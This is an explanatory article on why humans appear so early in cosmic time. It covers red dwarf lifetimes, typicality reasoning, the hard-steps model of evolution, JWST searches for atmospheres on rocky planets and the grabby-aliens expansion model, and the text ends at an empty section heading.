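# The human earliness puzzle: why we appear so early in cosmic time

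## How early humans appear, and how the estimate is made

The universe is 13.8 billion years (13.8 Gyr) old, and its smallest stars will shine for about ten trillion years (10 Tyr). If life, and eventually observers, can arise on planets around these stars, then most observers should live long after the present, and humans belong to a small early minority. The size of that minority depends on astronomy, a model of evolution and a disputed rule for reasoning from a single case.

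Nearly all the remaining starlight will come from red dwarfs (M-dwarfs), which have roughly 0.08 to 0.5 times the Sun's mass and make up about three-quarters of all stars. Laughlin, Bodenheimer and Adams (1997), in *The End of the Main Sequence*, calculated that the smallest of them burn hydrogen for about 10 trillion years. They last this long because they are dim, and so use their fuel slowly, and because they use a larger share of it. The Sun fuses only the hydrogen in its core, about 10 percent of its supply, whereas convection in a red dwarf carries nearly all its hydrogen through the center (*Astronomy*, 2015).

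A long-lived star matters here only if life can start near it. A star's habitable zone is the range of distances at which a planet's surface can hold liquid water. Loeb (2016), in *On the Habitability of Our Universe*, estimates this distance by setting the starlight that warms each unit of surface equal to the heat that the surface radiates at about 300 kelvin. The distance grows as the square root of the star's brightness, so a star 400 times fainter than the Sun has a habitable zone twenty times closer in. The nearest star to the Sun, the red dwarf Proxima Centauri, has an Earth-mass planet in its habitable zone, and that planet orbits about twenty times closer to its star than Earth does to the Sun. Flares and lost atmospheres may still make such planets unsuitable for life.

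In *Solar Hegemony*, Kipping (2025) discusses two oddities together: humans live in the first 0.1% of the era in which stars shine, and they orbit a star unlike most others.

### Why an early date would be surprising

Some observers have to come early, so humanity's early date is surprising only if we also assume that humans are typical. This typicality assumption holds that humans should reason as if they were a random draw from some class of observers or civilizations, called the reference class. Kipping defends it as ordinary statistics, since a random sample from an unknown distribution is unlikely to come from the far end of a tail. Philosophers have more exact versions. The main ones are the self-sampling assumption, which treats humans as a random draw from the observers who actually exist, and the self-indication assumption, which also favors hypotheses with more observers. These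 can lead to different conclusions about what earliness implies.

Hartle and Srednicki (2007) reject the premise in *Are We Typical?*. They imagine that one theory predicts a vast population of intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere and a rival theory predicts none. It would be absurd, they argue, to reject the first theory merely because it makes humans a minority in the solar system. They call this mistake a "selection fallacy". No process picked humans from a pool that also held Jovians, so a theory should get credit for predicting the humans who exist, whatever it predicts about Jupiter. By the same reasoning, the number of observers who may live around red dwarfs in 5 trillion years is irrelevant, so our early appearance is not a puzzle.

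Page (2007), in *Typicality Defended*, replies with a toy universe of 1,000 regions, each with one observer. One observer sees result A, and the other 999 see result B. Both results certainly occur, but each observer sees only one, so the probabilities of seeing A and seeing B must add up to one. Page sets them at 0.001 and 0.999. Almost any theory of a large enough universe guarantees that somebody sees what humans see, so without some such rule, cosmologists could hardly use observations to test one theory against another. Losing those tests seems unacceptable, though Page's argument does not prove that humans are typical. Page grants that no physical selection took place, and that human earliness is evidence against a theory on which early observers are atypical but does not refute it, because the theory can still be the more probable one if it was plausible enough to begin with.

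Ćirković and Balbi (2019) raise a separate doubt in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*. They argue that "a typical date" has no clear meaning, unlike "a typical place", because the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales but changes over time. Its future may also be endless, and an average over an endless future can be zero or fail to exist. They accept reasoning about typical dates within a bounded period, such as the era of star formation, if one knows how the conditions for life change during it. The earliness calculations are bounded because they stop when the last star dies, but they still need a forecast of habitability over trillions of years, which is hard to make.

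### The calculation of Loeb, Batista and Sloan

Loeb, Batista and Sloan (2016), in *Relative Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time*, supplied the astrophysical model on which Kipping later built. They follow a fixed quantity of matter as the universe expands and ask how the probability of life is distributed over dates t:

dP/dt = (1/N) ∫ dt′ ∫ dm ξ(m) ρ(t′) η(m) p g(t − t′, m)

The double integral runs over every earlier date t′ at which stars formed and every stellar mass m. Dividing by N makes the total equal to one, so the result compares epochs but does not estimate how common life is.

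The star formation rate, ρ, comes from a fit to observations of galaxies:

ρ(z) = 0.015 (1 + z)^2.7 / (1 + [(1 + z)/2.9]^5.6)

The unit is solar masses per year per cubic megaparsec, and z is redshift, which measures how much the universe has expanded since the light was emitted (zero today, higher in the past). In this fit, the rate peaked near z = 2 at about nine times its present value. For the future, Loeb and colleagues assumed that star formation will decline on a timescale of about 50 Gyr as galaxies use up their cold gas. Using 20 Gyr instead did not noticeably change their results.

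The distribution of stellar masses, ξ(m), gives the relative numbers of small and large stars at birth, and small ones dominate. The window function g equals 1 while a star of mass m still shines and 0 afterwards, so it depends on the star's lifetime. With m in solar masses, the lifetimes are:

- 10 Gyr × m^−2.5 for stars between 0.75 and 3 solar masses
- 7.6 Gyr × m^−3.5 between 0.25 and 0.75
- 53 Gyr × m^−2.1 between 0.08 and 0.25

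A star like the Sun has an estimated lifetime of 10 Gyr. For Proxima Centauri, at 0.12 solar masses, the estimate is 53 Gyr × 86, or about 4.5 Tyr. At 0.08 solar masses, the minimum for sustained hydrogen burning, the multiplier is 201 and the lifetime is 10.7 Tyr.

The remaining factors are η, the share of stars with an Earth-mass planet in the habitable zone, and p, the chance that life arises on such a planet. Loeb and colleagues hold both constant across all stars, so both cancel against N. They treat p as constant because they don't know how it varies. They had data for η, about 6% for Sun-like stars and 24% for red dwarfs, but the errors were so wide that they preferred a single value. Using the measured shares would give red dwarfs still more weight and make humans look earlier.

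With all hydrogen-burning stars included, the probability peaks near 10 Tyr, around stars of about 0.1 solar masses, and the present falls within the first 0.1%. With only stars close to the Sun's mass, the peak falls at the present. Extending that range down to a quarter of a solar mass moves the peak a hundredfold into the future, even though the smallest stars are still excluded.

Loeb and colleagues plot probability per logarithmic interval of time, and it peaks at 10 Tyr. On this scale, the period from 1 to 10 Tyr gets as much room as the period from 1 to 10 Gyr. The number of habitable planets at any one moment must peak long before 10 Tyr, because the number of shining stars can only fall once star formation has ended. The 0.1% is a cumulative share, so it does not depend on the choice of axis.

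### Planets formed, planets existing, observers arriving

The estimate of human earliness depends on whether one counts the planets that form, the habitable planets that exist at a given date, or the first arrivals of observers.

*On The History and Future of Cosmic Planet Formation* (Behroozi and Peeples, 2015) counts planets as they form and estimates that Earth formed after 80% of the Earth-like planets that exist today, which makes it a latecomer. *Cosmological Constraints on Terrestrial Planet Formation* had similarly estimated that the average Earth-like planet is 1.8 ± 0.9 Gyr older than Earth. But a civilization can compare its planet only with those that have formed by the time it builds telescopes. Humans built theirs about 4.6 Gyr after Earth formed, while the Milky Way currently needs about 20 Gyr to double its stock of stars. If a species took much longer, many more planets would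 have formed after its own, and it would conclude that its planet was early.

Counting future planets as well removes that bias and reverses the ranking, with Earth forming before 92% of all the Earth-like planets the universe will ever make. This figure excludes planets around red dwarfs, because Behroozi and Peeples count only stars of 0.6 to 1.4 solar masses, but it depends on how much gas eventually forms stars. Only 8% of the gas available in and around galaxies had become stars when Earth formed, and they assume that the rest will continue to cool and collapse, mostly between 100 Gyr and 1 Tyr from now. Loeb and colleagues expect star formation to be nearly over within 60 Gyr. If they are right, most of the planets counted in the 92% will never form. Even with the generous assumption about gas, the figure for the Milky Way and Andromeda alone is an unremarkable 61%.

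Behroozi and Peeples then apply the typicality assumption to the 92%. Suppose Earth hosts the first of N civilizations that will ever exist. Combining the chance that the first appears this early with a prior proportional to 1/N makes the probability of each N proportional to 0.92^(N − 1). This gives an 8% chance that humans are the only civilization there will ever be, and an expected total of 12.5. The 8% is an upper bound, since any earlier civilization would rule out N = 1.

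The 2016 formula counts the habitable planets that exist at a given date, although Loeb and colleagues speak of life emerging. Its window function, g, stays at 1 for as long as the star shines, so the same planet is counted again at every moment of its star's life. That lasts 10 Gyr for a star like the Sun and 10.7 Tyr, about a thousand times as long, for the smallest possible star. Kipping counts much the same thing in a simulation of a million stars, adding up the viable "seats" for observers at each date until none remain, at about 10.7 Tyr.

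Each planet, however, has only one first arrival of observers. If every habitable planet produced observers after a fixed delay of 4.6 Gyr, a red dwarf's planet would contribute one arrival, just as Earth does, and arrivals would trail star formation by 4.6 Gyr. Humans would then look ordinary or even late, depending on how many stars are still to form, and the trillions of years that red dwarfs shine would make no difference. Converting planet-time into arrivals therefore requires a model of how the chance of observers grows with the time available.

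### The hard-steps rule

Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, restates a 1983 model in which intelligent observers arise from dead matter through a series of necessary steps. Some steps are easy and happen almost at once on any suitable planet. A hard step has an expected waiting time far longer than the time available, so most planets never complete it. Carter compares this to rolling two sixes in a row, which is easy with hundreds of throws but hard with a dozen.

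Take a single step that occurs at random with an average waiting time τ. The chance that it occurs within a time T is 1 − e^(−T/τ). When τ is much longer than T, this is very nearly T/τ, so doubling the time doubles the chance. Now take n such steps that must occur in order. Multiply their rates, 1/τ₁ to 1/τₙ, and integrate over every ordered set of dates between 0 and T. Those sets fill a fraction 1/n! of an n-dimensional cube with sides of length T, which gives

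P(T) ≈ Tⁿ / (n! τ₁ τ₂ … τₙ)

Nobody knows the waiting times for the hard steps, but they cancel when we compare the chances of completing all the steps in two different windows. The chance grows as T^n, where T is the length of the window and n is the number of steps. With n = 6, a window ten times longer gives a million times the chance.

Cancer researchers have used the same mathematical model since 1953, with mutations as the steps, and the predicted power law appears in the ages at which people develop cancer. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) draws this parallel and shows that the rule survives several complications, such as fixed delays (which merely shorten T) and steps that succeed or fail once and for all. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) takes up the separate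 question of whether evolution contained any hard steps.

### Percentiles for arrival dates

Hanson and colleagues put the power law into a formula for the dates at which advanced life arrives:

α(t) = q ∫ (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹ ρ(b) [H(L̄) − H(t − b)] db

Here b is the date of a star's birth, and ρ(b) is the formation rate of stars suited to life, taken to peak at 12 Gyr because nearby explosions sterilized many early planets. H(L) is the share of planets with lifetimes up to L, and L̄ is the longest lifetime allowed. The bracket therefore picks out planets that are still habitable at age t − b, and the factor (t − b)ⁿ⁻¹ is the rate at which a planet of that age produces its first observers. The constant q scales the total to one, so, as the blog post *Humans Are Early* stresses, the result does not depend on how rare advanced life is. The formula gives the likely date of advanced life, given that it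 arises somewhere.

Setting n = 1 turns the power-law factor into 1, and what remains is a count of habitable planets existing at t. The calculation of Loeb and colleagues thus amounts to an arrival calculation with a single hard step. More steps push arrivals later. Hanson and colleagues take n = 6 as their middle estimate and report where today falls among all arrivals:

| Longest planet lifetime allowed | Hard steps | Arrivals before today |
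|---|---|---|
| 10 Gyr | 6 | below 10.6% |
| 15 Gyr | 3 | below 10% |
| 20 Gyr | 2 | below 8.4%, or 12.4% with heavier stars favored |
| Over 1 Tyr | any number | below 1%, but with heavier stars favored only if n exceeds 1.5 |

"Favored" means that they multiply the distribution of stellar masses by the cube of the mass, which greatly reduces the weight given to red dwarfs. The limit on lifetime has an even stronger effect because it removes longer-lived planets altogether instead of shortening their windows. A limit of 10 Gyr therefore discards nearly every star smaller than the Sun.

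If one assumes that humans are typical, it would be a real anomaly for less than 1% of advanced life to have appeared by today, but 10% would not be very surprising. The paper's abstract obscures this difference by stating that more than 99% of advanced life appears after today unless n is below 3 and planets last less than 50 Gyr. Six steps with a 10 Gyr limit don't meet that exception, yet the body of the paper gives a bound of 10.6% for this case, not 1%. The strong form of the puzzle requires planets that stay habitable much longer than Earth will.

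It also needs the power law to hold over much longer windows, where the rule can give impossible probabilities, above one. Hanson and colleagues let lifetimes run up to 20,000 Gyr, which is 2,000 times a 10 Gyr window. With n = 6, the chance of producing observers would grow by a factor of 2,000⁶, or about 6 × 10¹⁹. If an Earth-like planet has a better chance than one in 6 × 10¹⁹ of producing observers within 10 Gyr, the rule gives the longest-lived planets a probability above one. Behroozi and Peeples estimate that the observable universe has about 10²⁰ Earth-like planets, so the rule holds over the full range only if no more than one or two of them would produce observers within 10 Gyr.

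The actual condition is stricter, since each of the six steps must take much longer on average than the longest window. A step with an average wait of 100 Gyr is hard on Earth but almost certain to happen within 1 Tyr, so the exponent drops from six to five for windows that long.

Even so, humans are early as long as success is rare. If the chance of success within 10 Gyr is one in a trillion and the six steps are equally hard, the rule breaks down at around 1 Tyr, where it would give a probability of one. But a planet that stays habitable for several trillion years would still almost certainly produce observers, far later than today. If the chance within 10 Gyr is instead one in ten, the longest-lived planet is at most ten times as likely as Earth to produce observers, and humans would be only moderately early.

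## Explanations from stars, planets and the pace of evolution

Humans look early mainly because red dwarfs have trillions of years left to shine. Red dwarfs are also the most common and longest-lived stars, which raises the related question of why humans orbit a yellow star instead. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Wolf asked this in 2018, weighting each kind of star by its numbers, the width of its habitable zone and its lifetime. Kipping (2021), in *Formulation & Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox*, objected that a weight proportional to lifetime can push a probability above one. For example, if 5% of the habitable planets around Sun-like stars produce observers, the planets of a star that lives 100 times longer would get a probability of 500%.

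### Luck

Kipping's own formula avoids this by treating the whole passage from chemistry to intelligence as one random event, with a rate λ per habitable planet. The chance that it happens within a time T is 1 − e^(−λT), which levels off at one. Given that intelligence has arisen, the chance that its star is Sun-like is

P = n₁(1 − e^(−λT₁)) / [n₁(1 − e^(−λT₁)) + n₂(1 − e^(−λT₂))]

where n₁ and T₁ are the number and average lifetime of Sun-like stars (0.55 to 1.6 solar masses), and n₂ and T₂ are the same for red dwarfs. Red dwarfs are about five times as numerous, and Kipping puts the average lifetimes at 31 and 651 Gyr. If intelligence arises fast, both exponentials vanish, only the numbers of stars matter, and the chance is about 1 in 6. If intelligence is rare, each bracket shrinks to λT, the unknown λ cancels, and the chance falls to about 1 in 100.

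Odds of 1 in 6 need no explanation. The 1 in 100 is harder to attribute to chance, but it largely restates the earliness puzzle, because nearly all of those 651 Gyr lie in the future. No red dwarf has yet had more than 13.8 Gyr to produce a civilization, so among the civilizations that have arisen by now, the odds should be closer to 1 in 6. On the other hand, Kipping's single event is equivalent to one hard step. With two hard steps, the chance of success would grow as the square of the time available, and the same average lifetimes would give odds of about 1 in 2,200.

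Earth's history doesn't settle which limit applies. Intelligence took about 4.4 Gyr to appear here, and Kipping's estimate of the rate λ from that delay has a most probable value of zero and a median of 0.26 per Gyr. A high rate would also fill the universe with civilizations, but nobody has detected any.

Kipping returned to the problem in a 2025 paper, *Solar Hegemony*, which tests luck against two rival explanations. It uses only two data points, the present date and the Sun's mass. Its two adjustable quantities are a minimum stellar mass, below which stars produce no observers, and a time limit, counted from a star's birth, after which a planet can no longer give rise to them.

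Kipping simulates a million stars to find how probable the present date and the Sun's mass are for any given minimum mass and window. Each star has a birth date drawn at random from the history of star formation and a mass drawn at random from the distribution of stellar masses. Every 0.1 Gyr, the simulation counts the stars that could host observers. A star counts if it exceeds the minimum mass, still burns hydrogen, has not outlived its window and began steady burning at least 3 Gyr earlier, the time that multicellular life took to appear on Earth. The share of the total count that falls at 13.8 Gyr gives the probability of the date. The distribution of masses among the stars counted at that time gives the probability of the Sun's mass, and the product of the two probabilities is the likelihood. Kipping uses a uniform prior for the minimum mass, from 0.08 to 1 solar mass, and a prior for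 the window that is uniform on a logarithmic scale, from Earth's age to 10 Tyr.

Kipping compares the hypotheses by their Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The data are 1,597 times more probable if red dwarfs are barren than if we are early by luck, and 32.7 times more probable than if short windows are the only explanation. Adding short windows to barren red dwarfs does not improve on barren red dwarfs alone. When both explanations are included, the minimum stellar mass exceeds 0.45 solar masses at 2 sigma (about 95% probability), which excludes about three-quarters of all stars, while the window is only required to be shorter than 7.6 Tyr. Fixing the window at 10 Gyr gives the most lenient mass limit, 0.34 solar masses at 2 sigma, or 0.74 at 1 sigma.

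The figure of 1,597 overstates the case against luck. Kipping counts the total time that planets are habitable, rather than when observers first arrive on them. If each planet produces observers only once, after a few billion years, the present date is very weak evidence against luck. Kipping also picked the date and the star because they are the two clearly unusual facts about humanity's home, and testing facts chosen for being unusual exaggerates the surprise.

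For the earliness puzzle alone, the 33 to 1 result against short windows is a poor reason to reject them. Dividing one Bayes factor by the other shows that short windows beat luck by about 49 to 1, because they explain the date. They can't explain the Sun's mass. A minimum mass just below the Sun's is bound to explain that well, because it leaves few other masses for a star with observers to have.

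### Red dwarfs that produce no observers

There are good physical reasons to doubt that planets of red dwarfs can support life. These stars take between about 200 million years, for the larger ones, and 2.5 billion years, for the smallest, to reach a steady brightness, and they are brighter before then. A planet that will later be in the habitable zone is therefore too hot at first and may enter a runaway greenhouse state from which it never recovers. Because the habitable zone is close to the star, tides tend to turn one face of the planet permanently toward the star, and its air may then freeze on the dark side. Flares and high-energy radiation also strip gas from the atmosphere. According to the review *Stellar impact on exoplanetary atmospheric evolution and habitability* (2026), habitable-zone planets of red dwarfs may have received total doses of X-rays and extreme ultraviolet light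 orders of magnitude above Earth's.

The "cosmic shoreline" is a proposed boundary between planets that keep their air and planets that lose it. Which side a planet falls on depends on its escape velocity and how much radiation it has absorbed. Astronomers can test the idea with the James Webb Space Telescope in two ways. They can measure how much light disappears when a planet passes behind its star, which gives the temperature of the planet's dayside. A bare rock has a hot dayside because no air carries heat to the night side. They can also look for gases that absorb some of the starlight when the planet crosses in front of the star.

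So far, most of the planets tested look like bare rocks. Connors, Monaghan and colleagues (2026), in *GJ 3929 b as the First Complete Rocky Worlds DDT Data Set*, list results based on dayside temperatures. The innermost planet of TRAPPIST-1, a very small red dwarf with seven roughly Earth-sized planets, is probably bare. The next one out is either bare or has thin air, and the data for several planets around other stars fit bare rock. GJ 3929 b also fits bare rock after four observations, though it could still have thin air. *JWST COMPASS Program* (2026) reports no strong atmospheric signal from most rocky planets of red dwarfs, including in transit studies of ten of them. But many of these planets are far too hot for life anyway. GJ 3929 b receives 17 times as much starlight as Earth and was among the planets in its survey least likely to have kept any air.

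The better test is TRAPPIST-1 e, which lies in the habitable zone. Glidden, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *JWST-TST DREAMS*, analyzed four transits and found no strong evidence for or against an atmosphere. Bare rock and nitrogen-rich air with traces of carbon dioxide and methane both fit the data adequately. The star's changing bright and dark patches complicate the analysis because they leave marks in the spectrum that resemble those of gases. To remove the star's contribution, a program of 15 further transits pairs planet e with planet b and divides one spectrum by the other. In the first observations, described in *JWST TRAPPIST-1 e/b Program* (2025), the correction brought planet e's spectrum closer to a flat line, which is consistent with bare rock or high clouds. The program was still running in August 2026, when *Leveraging Impact Parameter to Mitigate the Transit Light Source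 Effect* (2026) noted that an earlier trial of the method, on planets b and c, had reduced the star's imprint but not removed it.

Another planet, LHS 1140 b, seemed to settle the matter for a few weeks in 2026, but the evidence is now in doubt. It has 5.6 times Earth's mass and orbits in the habitable zone of a quiet red dwarf more than 3 Gyr old. Cherubim, Vissapragada and colleagues (2026), in *Helium escaping from the atmosphere of a nearby rocky exoplanet*, reported helium escaping from the planet. They detected it from the ground in 2024 but not in 2025, and inferred that the escape varies. Bennett, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *No Helium Detected in LHS 1140 b from Four JWST NIRISS/SOSS Transits*, then found no helium in Webb observations from 2023 to 2026, each sensitive enough to have shown the reported signal. They conclude that the original detection may be spurious, unless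 helium is detectable in at most about half of all transits. *Strict Limits on Helium Absorption from LHS 1140 b* (Radica, 2026) and *No Persistent Helium Absorption in LHS 1140 b* (2026) also reported no detection. These results don't show that the planet is airless, since an atmosphere can exist without leaking detectable helium.

The Webb results suggest that planets of red dwarfs are barren, but the evidence is much weaker than the explanation needs. If intelligence is rare, Kipping's 2021 formula makes a Sun-like star its likelier home only if planets of red dwarfs are about 100 times less likely than those of Sun-like stars to produce it. Even if one red-dwarf planet in ten kept its air, astronomers would have a 12% chance of finding 20 airless planets in a row. One in ten is far too many for the explanation to work unless something else stops life on those planets.

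Hanson and colleagues object more fundamentally that the usual hazards make red-dwarf planets bad places to repeat Earth's history, but rule out observers only if observers must follow a similar path. Ocean worlds, which may make up a large fraction of planets, would escape most of these hazards. LHS 1140 b could be one, since its density is consistent with a planet that is 9 to 19% water by mass. The objection is reasonable for life but less convincing for civilizations. Open water needs an atmosphere above it, and a species confined to water could not use fire, which on Earth came before metalworking and everything built on it. However, nobody knows whether fire is the only route to advanced technology.

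### Planets whose window closes early

A planet can also become uninhabitable long before its star dies. On Earth, volcanoes and moving plates return carbon to the air and help keep the climate stable. They depend on internal heat, which slowly runs out. O'Neill and colleagues estimated in 2016 that Earth's geological lifetime is about 10 Gyr, and Kipping takes this as the natural value for the window.

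With a 10 Gyr window, the last opportunity for observers comes at about 70 Gyr instead of 10.7 Tyr, because the last of Kipping's million stars forms at about 60 Gyr. Red dwarfs still outnumber other stars, but they no longer give observers more time to appear. The earlier calculation by Hanson and colleagues showed that even with six hard steps, humans could then fall near the 10th percentile of arrivals, which is only mildly early.

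A few exceptions could undermine this explanation. Under the power law with six hard steps, if just one planet in a million stayed habitable for 100 Gyr, these planets would produce as many civilizations as all the 10 Gyr planets together, as long as completing all six steps remains rare. Most of those civilizations would arise long after today. The 10 Gyr estimate is for Earth. A larger planet might hold its heat for longer, and tides from a nearby star could supply more, so it would be surprising if no planet in a million stayed habitable much longer. With one hard step or none, a few long-lived planets would matter far less.

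### Evolution without hard steps

Carter's case for hard steps rests on a coincidence between two timescales. Humans appeared about 4.6 Gyr after Earth formed, and on current estimates the planet has roughly another 1 Gyr before it becomes uninhabitable. The speed of evolution has no obvious connection to the aging of a star. Humans should have appeared on a younger Earth if evolution usually needed much less time than the star allows. But if it usually needs much more, the few planets where intelligent life evolves will tend to produce it late in their habitable window, as Earth did.

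Mills, Macalady and colleagues, in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, offer another reason for the delay: each stage had to wait until the environment allowed it. Their main example is oxygen. Earth's air contained almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and it reached roughly modern levels only about 400 million years ago. People need at least 53 to 59% of today's level to live somewhere permanently, and open fires need about 88%. Humans therefore could not have lived on Earth during the first 91% of its history, however fast evolution was. On this view, evolution went as fast as geological change allowed, and the steps themselves may have been easy.

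Biologists often infer that a step was improbable from the fact that it happened only once. The usual candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Mills and colleagues give three other ways to get a single surviving example:

- Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. The ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic organs by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, long regarded as a unique event. An amoeba, *Paulinella*, did much the same about 100 million years ago, but only three such species are known, and had they died out long ago, no one might ever have learned of them.
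- The first lineage to succeed may occupy the niche and shut out later ones.
- Success may destroy the conditions that made it possible. Oxygen from photosynthesis, for example, ended the chemistry in which life began.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. It predicts that hard steps will be roughly evenly spaced, even if they differ greatly in difficulty, and the five candidates fit this prediction, with an average gap of 0.84 Gyr. The environmental account also leaves Carter's coincidence in place, because we would still need to explain why oxygen took most of Earth's habitable lifetime to build up. If oxygen usually takes far longer to build up than planets stay habitable, oxygenation is itself a hard step, which Mills and colleagues accept is possible. If it usually builds up much faster, most observers should live on planets younger than Earth. Observations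 of other planets' atmospheres could decide between the two accounts, since oxygen-rich air should be common on old Earth-like planets if there are no hard steps and rare if photosynthesis or oxygenation was one.

An illustration shows how much the absence of hard steps would do for the earliness puzzle. Suppose that every habitable planet produces observers exactly 4.5 Gyr after its star forms, and that stars form at a rate proportional to t·e^(−t/4 Gyr), a common approximation that peaks 4 Gyr after the Big Bang. All civilizations that have arisen by today then come from stars born in the first 9.3 Gyr. With x = 9.3/4, their share of all the civilizations there will ever be is

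1 − e^(−x)(1 + x) ≈ 0.67

Humans would be at about the 67th percentile, later than most. If the formation of habitable stars peaks at 12 Gyr instead, as Hanson and colleagues assume, the rate becomes t³·e^(−t/4 Gyr) and humans would be at about the 21st percentile, which is still not unusually early.

This explanation implies a crowded universe. In the first version of the illustration, nearly four-fifths of the habitable planets that exist today are old enough to have produced observers already. Behroozi and Peeples estimate that there are 10²⁰ Earth-like planets, which would mean almost 10²⁰ civilizations in the observable universe. Astronomers have found no sign of any, but they have searched very little (Kipping repeats a comparison to a bathtub of water out of Earth's oceans) and could easily have missed civilizations that don't expand. With so many civilizations, though, we ought to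 see signs of expansion even if only a tiny fraction had spread across galaxies.

Perhaps only a minute fraction of planets form with the right mass and composition, and those few then produce observers on schedule. Mills and colleagues allow for such starting conditions. Observers could then be arbitrarily rare without changing the percentiles, which depend only on timing. This combination explains both our early date and the silence without hard steps, but it doesn't explain why observers took most of the available time to appear on Earth.

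## Grabby aliens as a deadline for other life

Barren red dwarfs, short windows and fast evolution all explain our early date by limiting where or when observers can arise. Hanson and colleagues propose instead that other civilizations will soon occupy the places where later observers would have arisen. A planet may stay habitable for trillions of years, but once an expanding civilization reaches it, no new species there will see an empty sky. Observers who see an empty sky must therefore live before civilizations fill space, however long the stars last.

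The physicist S. Jay Olson worked out the mathematics first. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, treated expanding civilizations like the bubbles in a phase transition such as boiling: they appear at random places and grow as spheres until they meet. The share of space still empty at time t is

g(t) = exp[−∫ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′]

where f(t′) is the rate at which expanding civilizations appear in each unit of volume, and V(t′, t) is the volume that one of them fills between t′ and t. The integral gives the average number of expansion waves that would have reached a given point by time t. For random, independent events, the chance that none has arrived is e raised to minus that average.

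Olson (2015), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, applied this to the dates of observers. If civilizations like ours follow the same timing as expanding ones, the dates when they appear in untouched galaxies are distributed as f(t) × g(t), where f(t) is the appearance rate and g(t) cuts off late dates as space fills. Olson used humanity's date to estimate how often expanders appear, and did not treat it as a puzzle. In the main model, planets could not produce observers more than 6 Gyr after they formed. Even without expanders, the average date was then 14.9 Gyr, with a standard deviation of 5.3 Gyr, so humanity's date of 13.8 Gyr was unremarkable. Hanson and colleagues instead used a hard-steps power law for the appearance rate. Under that rate, humans look very early if there are no expanders, and the cutoff becomes a possible explanation for our early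 date.

### The model and its three parameters

A grabby civilization is defined as one that expands in all directions at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it holds, and keeps that space unless another grabby civilization displaces it. The chance that one has arisen at a given place by time t grows as (t/k)ⁿ until another's frontier arrives, after which no grabby civilization can start there. The model's three unknowns are the power n, the expansion speed s, and the time constant k, which sets how often grabby civilizations arise.

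Earth's history provides an estimate of the power. If e hard steps occurred on Earth, they divide its habitable window of about 5.4 Gyr into e + 1 intervals, including the time left after the last step. The average interval is 5.4/(e + 1) Gyr. Setting this equal to the roughly 1.1 Gyr left for complex life gives e = 5.4/1.1 − 1, or about 4 steps. Setting it equal to the roughly 0.4 Gyr between Earth becoming habitable and life appearing gives about 12. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a cautious middle value and consider 3 to 12 plausible.

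Two intervals are too few to determine the number of hard steps. With six steps, the hard-steps model gives a 25% chance that the last interval exceeds 1.1 Gyr and a 37% chance that the first is shorter than 0.4 Gyr. Both observations are unremarkable, and they would be equally unremarkable with three or eight steps. The 0.4 Gyr interval is irrelevant if the origin of life was an easy step.

The model also applies the power law to whole regions of space, which contain planets of many ages. Hanson and colleagues find this accurate to within about a factor of two if n is at least 3, planets can stay habitable for more than 50 Gyr, and humans are not among the first grabby civilizations to arise. If planets can stay habitable only for short periods, the fit is worse because arrivals decline once star formation fades, while the power law keeps rising.

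Hanson and colleagues use humanity's date to set their model's time constant. They assume that humanity has some chance of giving rise to a grabby civilization within ten million years, and that our place and date are representative of where and when such civilizations start. This lets them treat today as a random draw from those start dates, even if humans never expand. They compare this to judging a planet's gravity from how high you could jump there, which you can do without jumping.

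Hanson and colleagues infer how fast grabby civilizations expand from the fact that we see none. In their model, these civilizations hold a third to a half of all space at the average date of origin, and most of the volumes in view would look much larger than the full Moon. They therefore largely rule out speeds below a third of light speed, and conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half of light speed.

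A civilization that expands at nearly the speed of light is hard to see coming because its frontier arrives soon after its first light. If a civilization starts expanding a billion light-years away at half the speed of light, then, ignoring the expansion of the universe, its first light reaches us after 1 Gyr and its frontier after 2 Gyr, so we could watch it coming for 1 Gyr. At 99% of light speed, we would have only about 10 million years. A fast civilization is therefore either still invisible or already here for most of history, and if it were already here, we would not have arisen.

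Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, gives a formula for this effect. If civilizations already occupy a share h of the universe and expand at v times the speed of light, the chance that an observer in empty space can see at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − h)^(1/v³ − 1)

If aliens occupied half the universe, our chance of seeing them would be 99% at an expansion speed of half light speed, 61% at three-quarters and 23% at nine-tenths. An empty sky would be more likely than not only above about 79% of light speed. If they occupied only a tenth of the universe, the chance of an empty sky would be 48% even at half light speed. Our empty sky therefore favors either very fast expansion or a universe that aliens have barely begun to fill.

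### The simulation

Hanson and colleagues simulate the model in four steps:

1. They choose coordinates that stretch with the universe, so that galaxies stay in place, and a time scale to match. On that time scale, a power of 6 becomes 18.
2. They scatter 100 million candidate civilizations at random through a cube and draw each one's date of origin from the power law. Opposite faces of the cube connect, so it has no edges.
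3. Starting with the earliest, they delete every candidate whose location an earlier surviving civilization has already reached.
4. They convert the survivors' dates into years by giving humanity a percentile among them and setting that point to 13.8 Gyr. They treat every percentile as equally likely and average the results.

Changing s or k only stretches the distances or times, so a single set of runs for each n covers every case.

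The deletion rule is easiest to follow in one dimension. In this made-up example, frontiers move along a line at one unit of distance per unit of time.

| Candidate | Position | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | Survives |
| B | 9 | 7 | Survives: A has only reached position 3 |
| C | 3 | 8 | Drops out: A reached position 3 at date 7 |
| D | 6 | 8 | Survives: A has reached position 4, and B position 8 |
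| E | 5 | 500 | Drops out: A and D met at position 5 at date 9 |

D also meets B at date 9, at position 7, which leaves no empty space between A and B. Candidate E represents a red dwarf's planet that would have produced observers long afterward. The ordinary earliness calculation counts E, which makes A, B and D look very early. But observers can arise in empty space on this stretch only before date 9, however long the planets last.

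### Predicted dates and meetings

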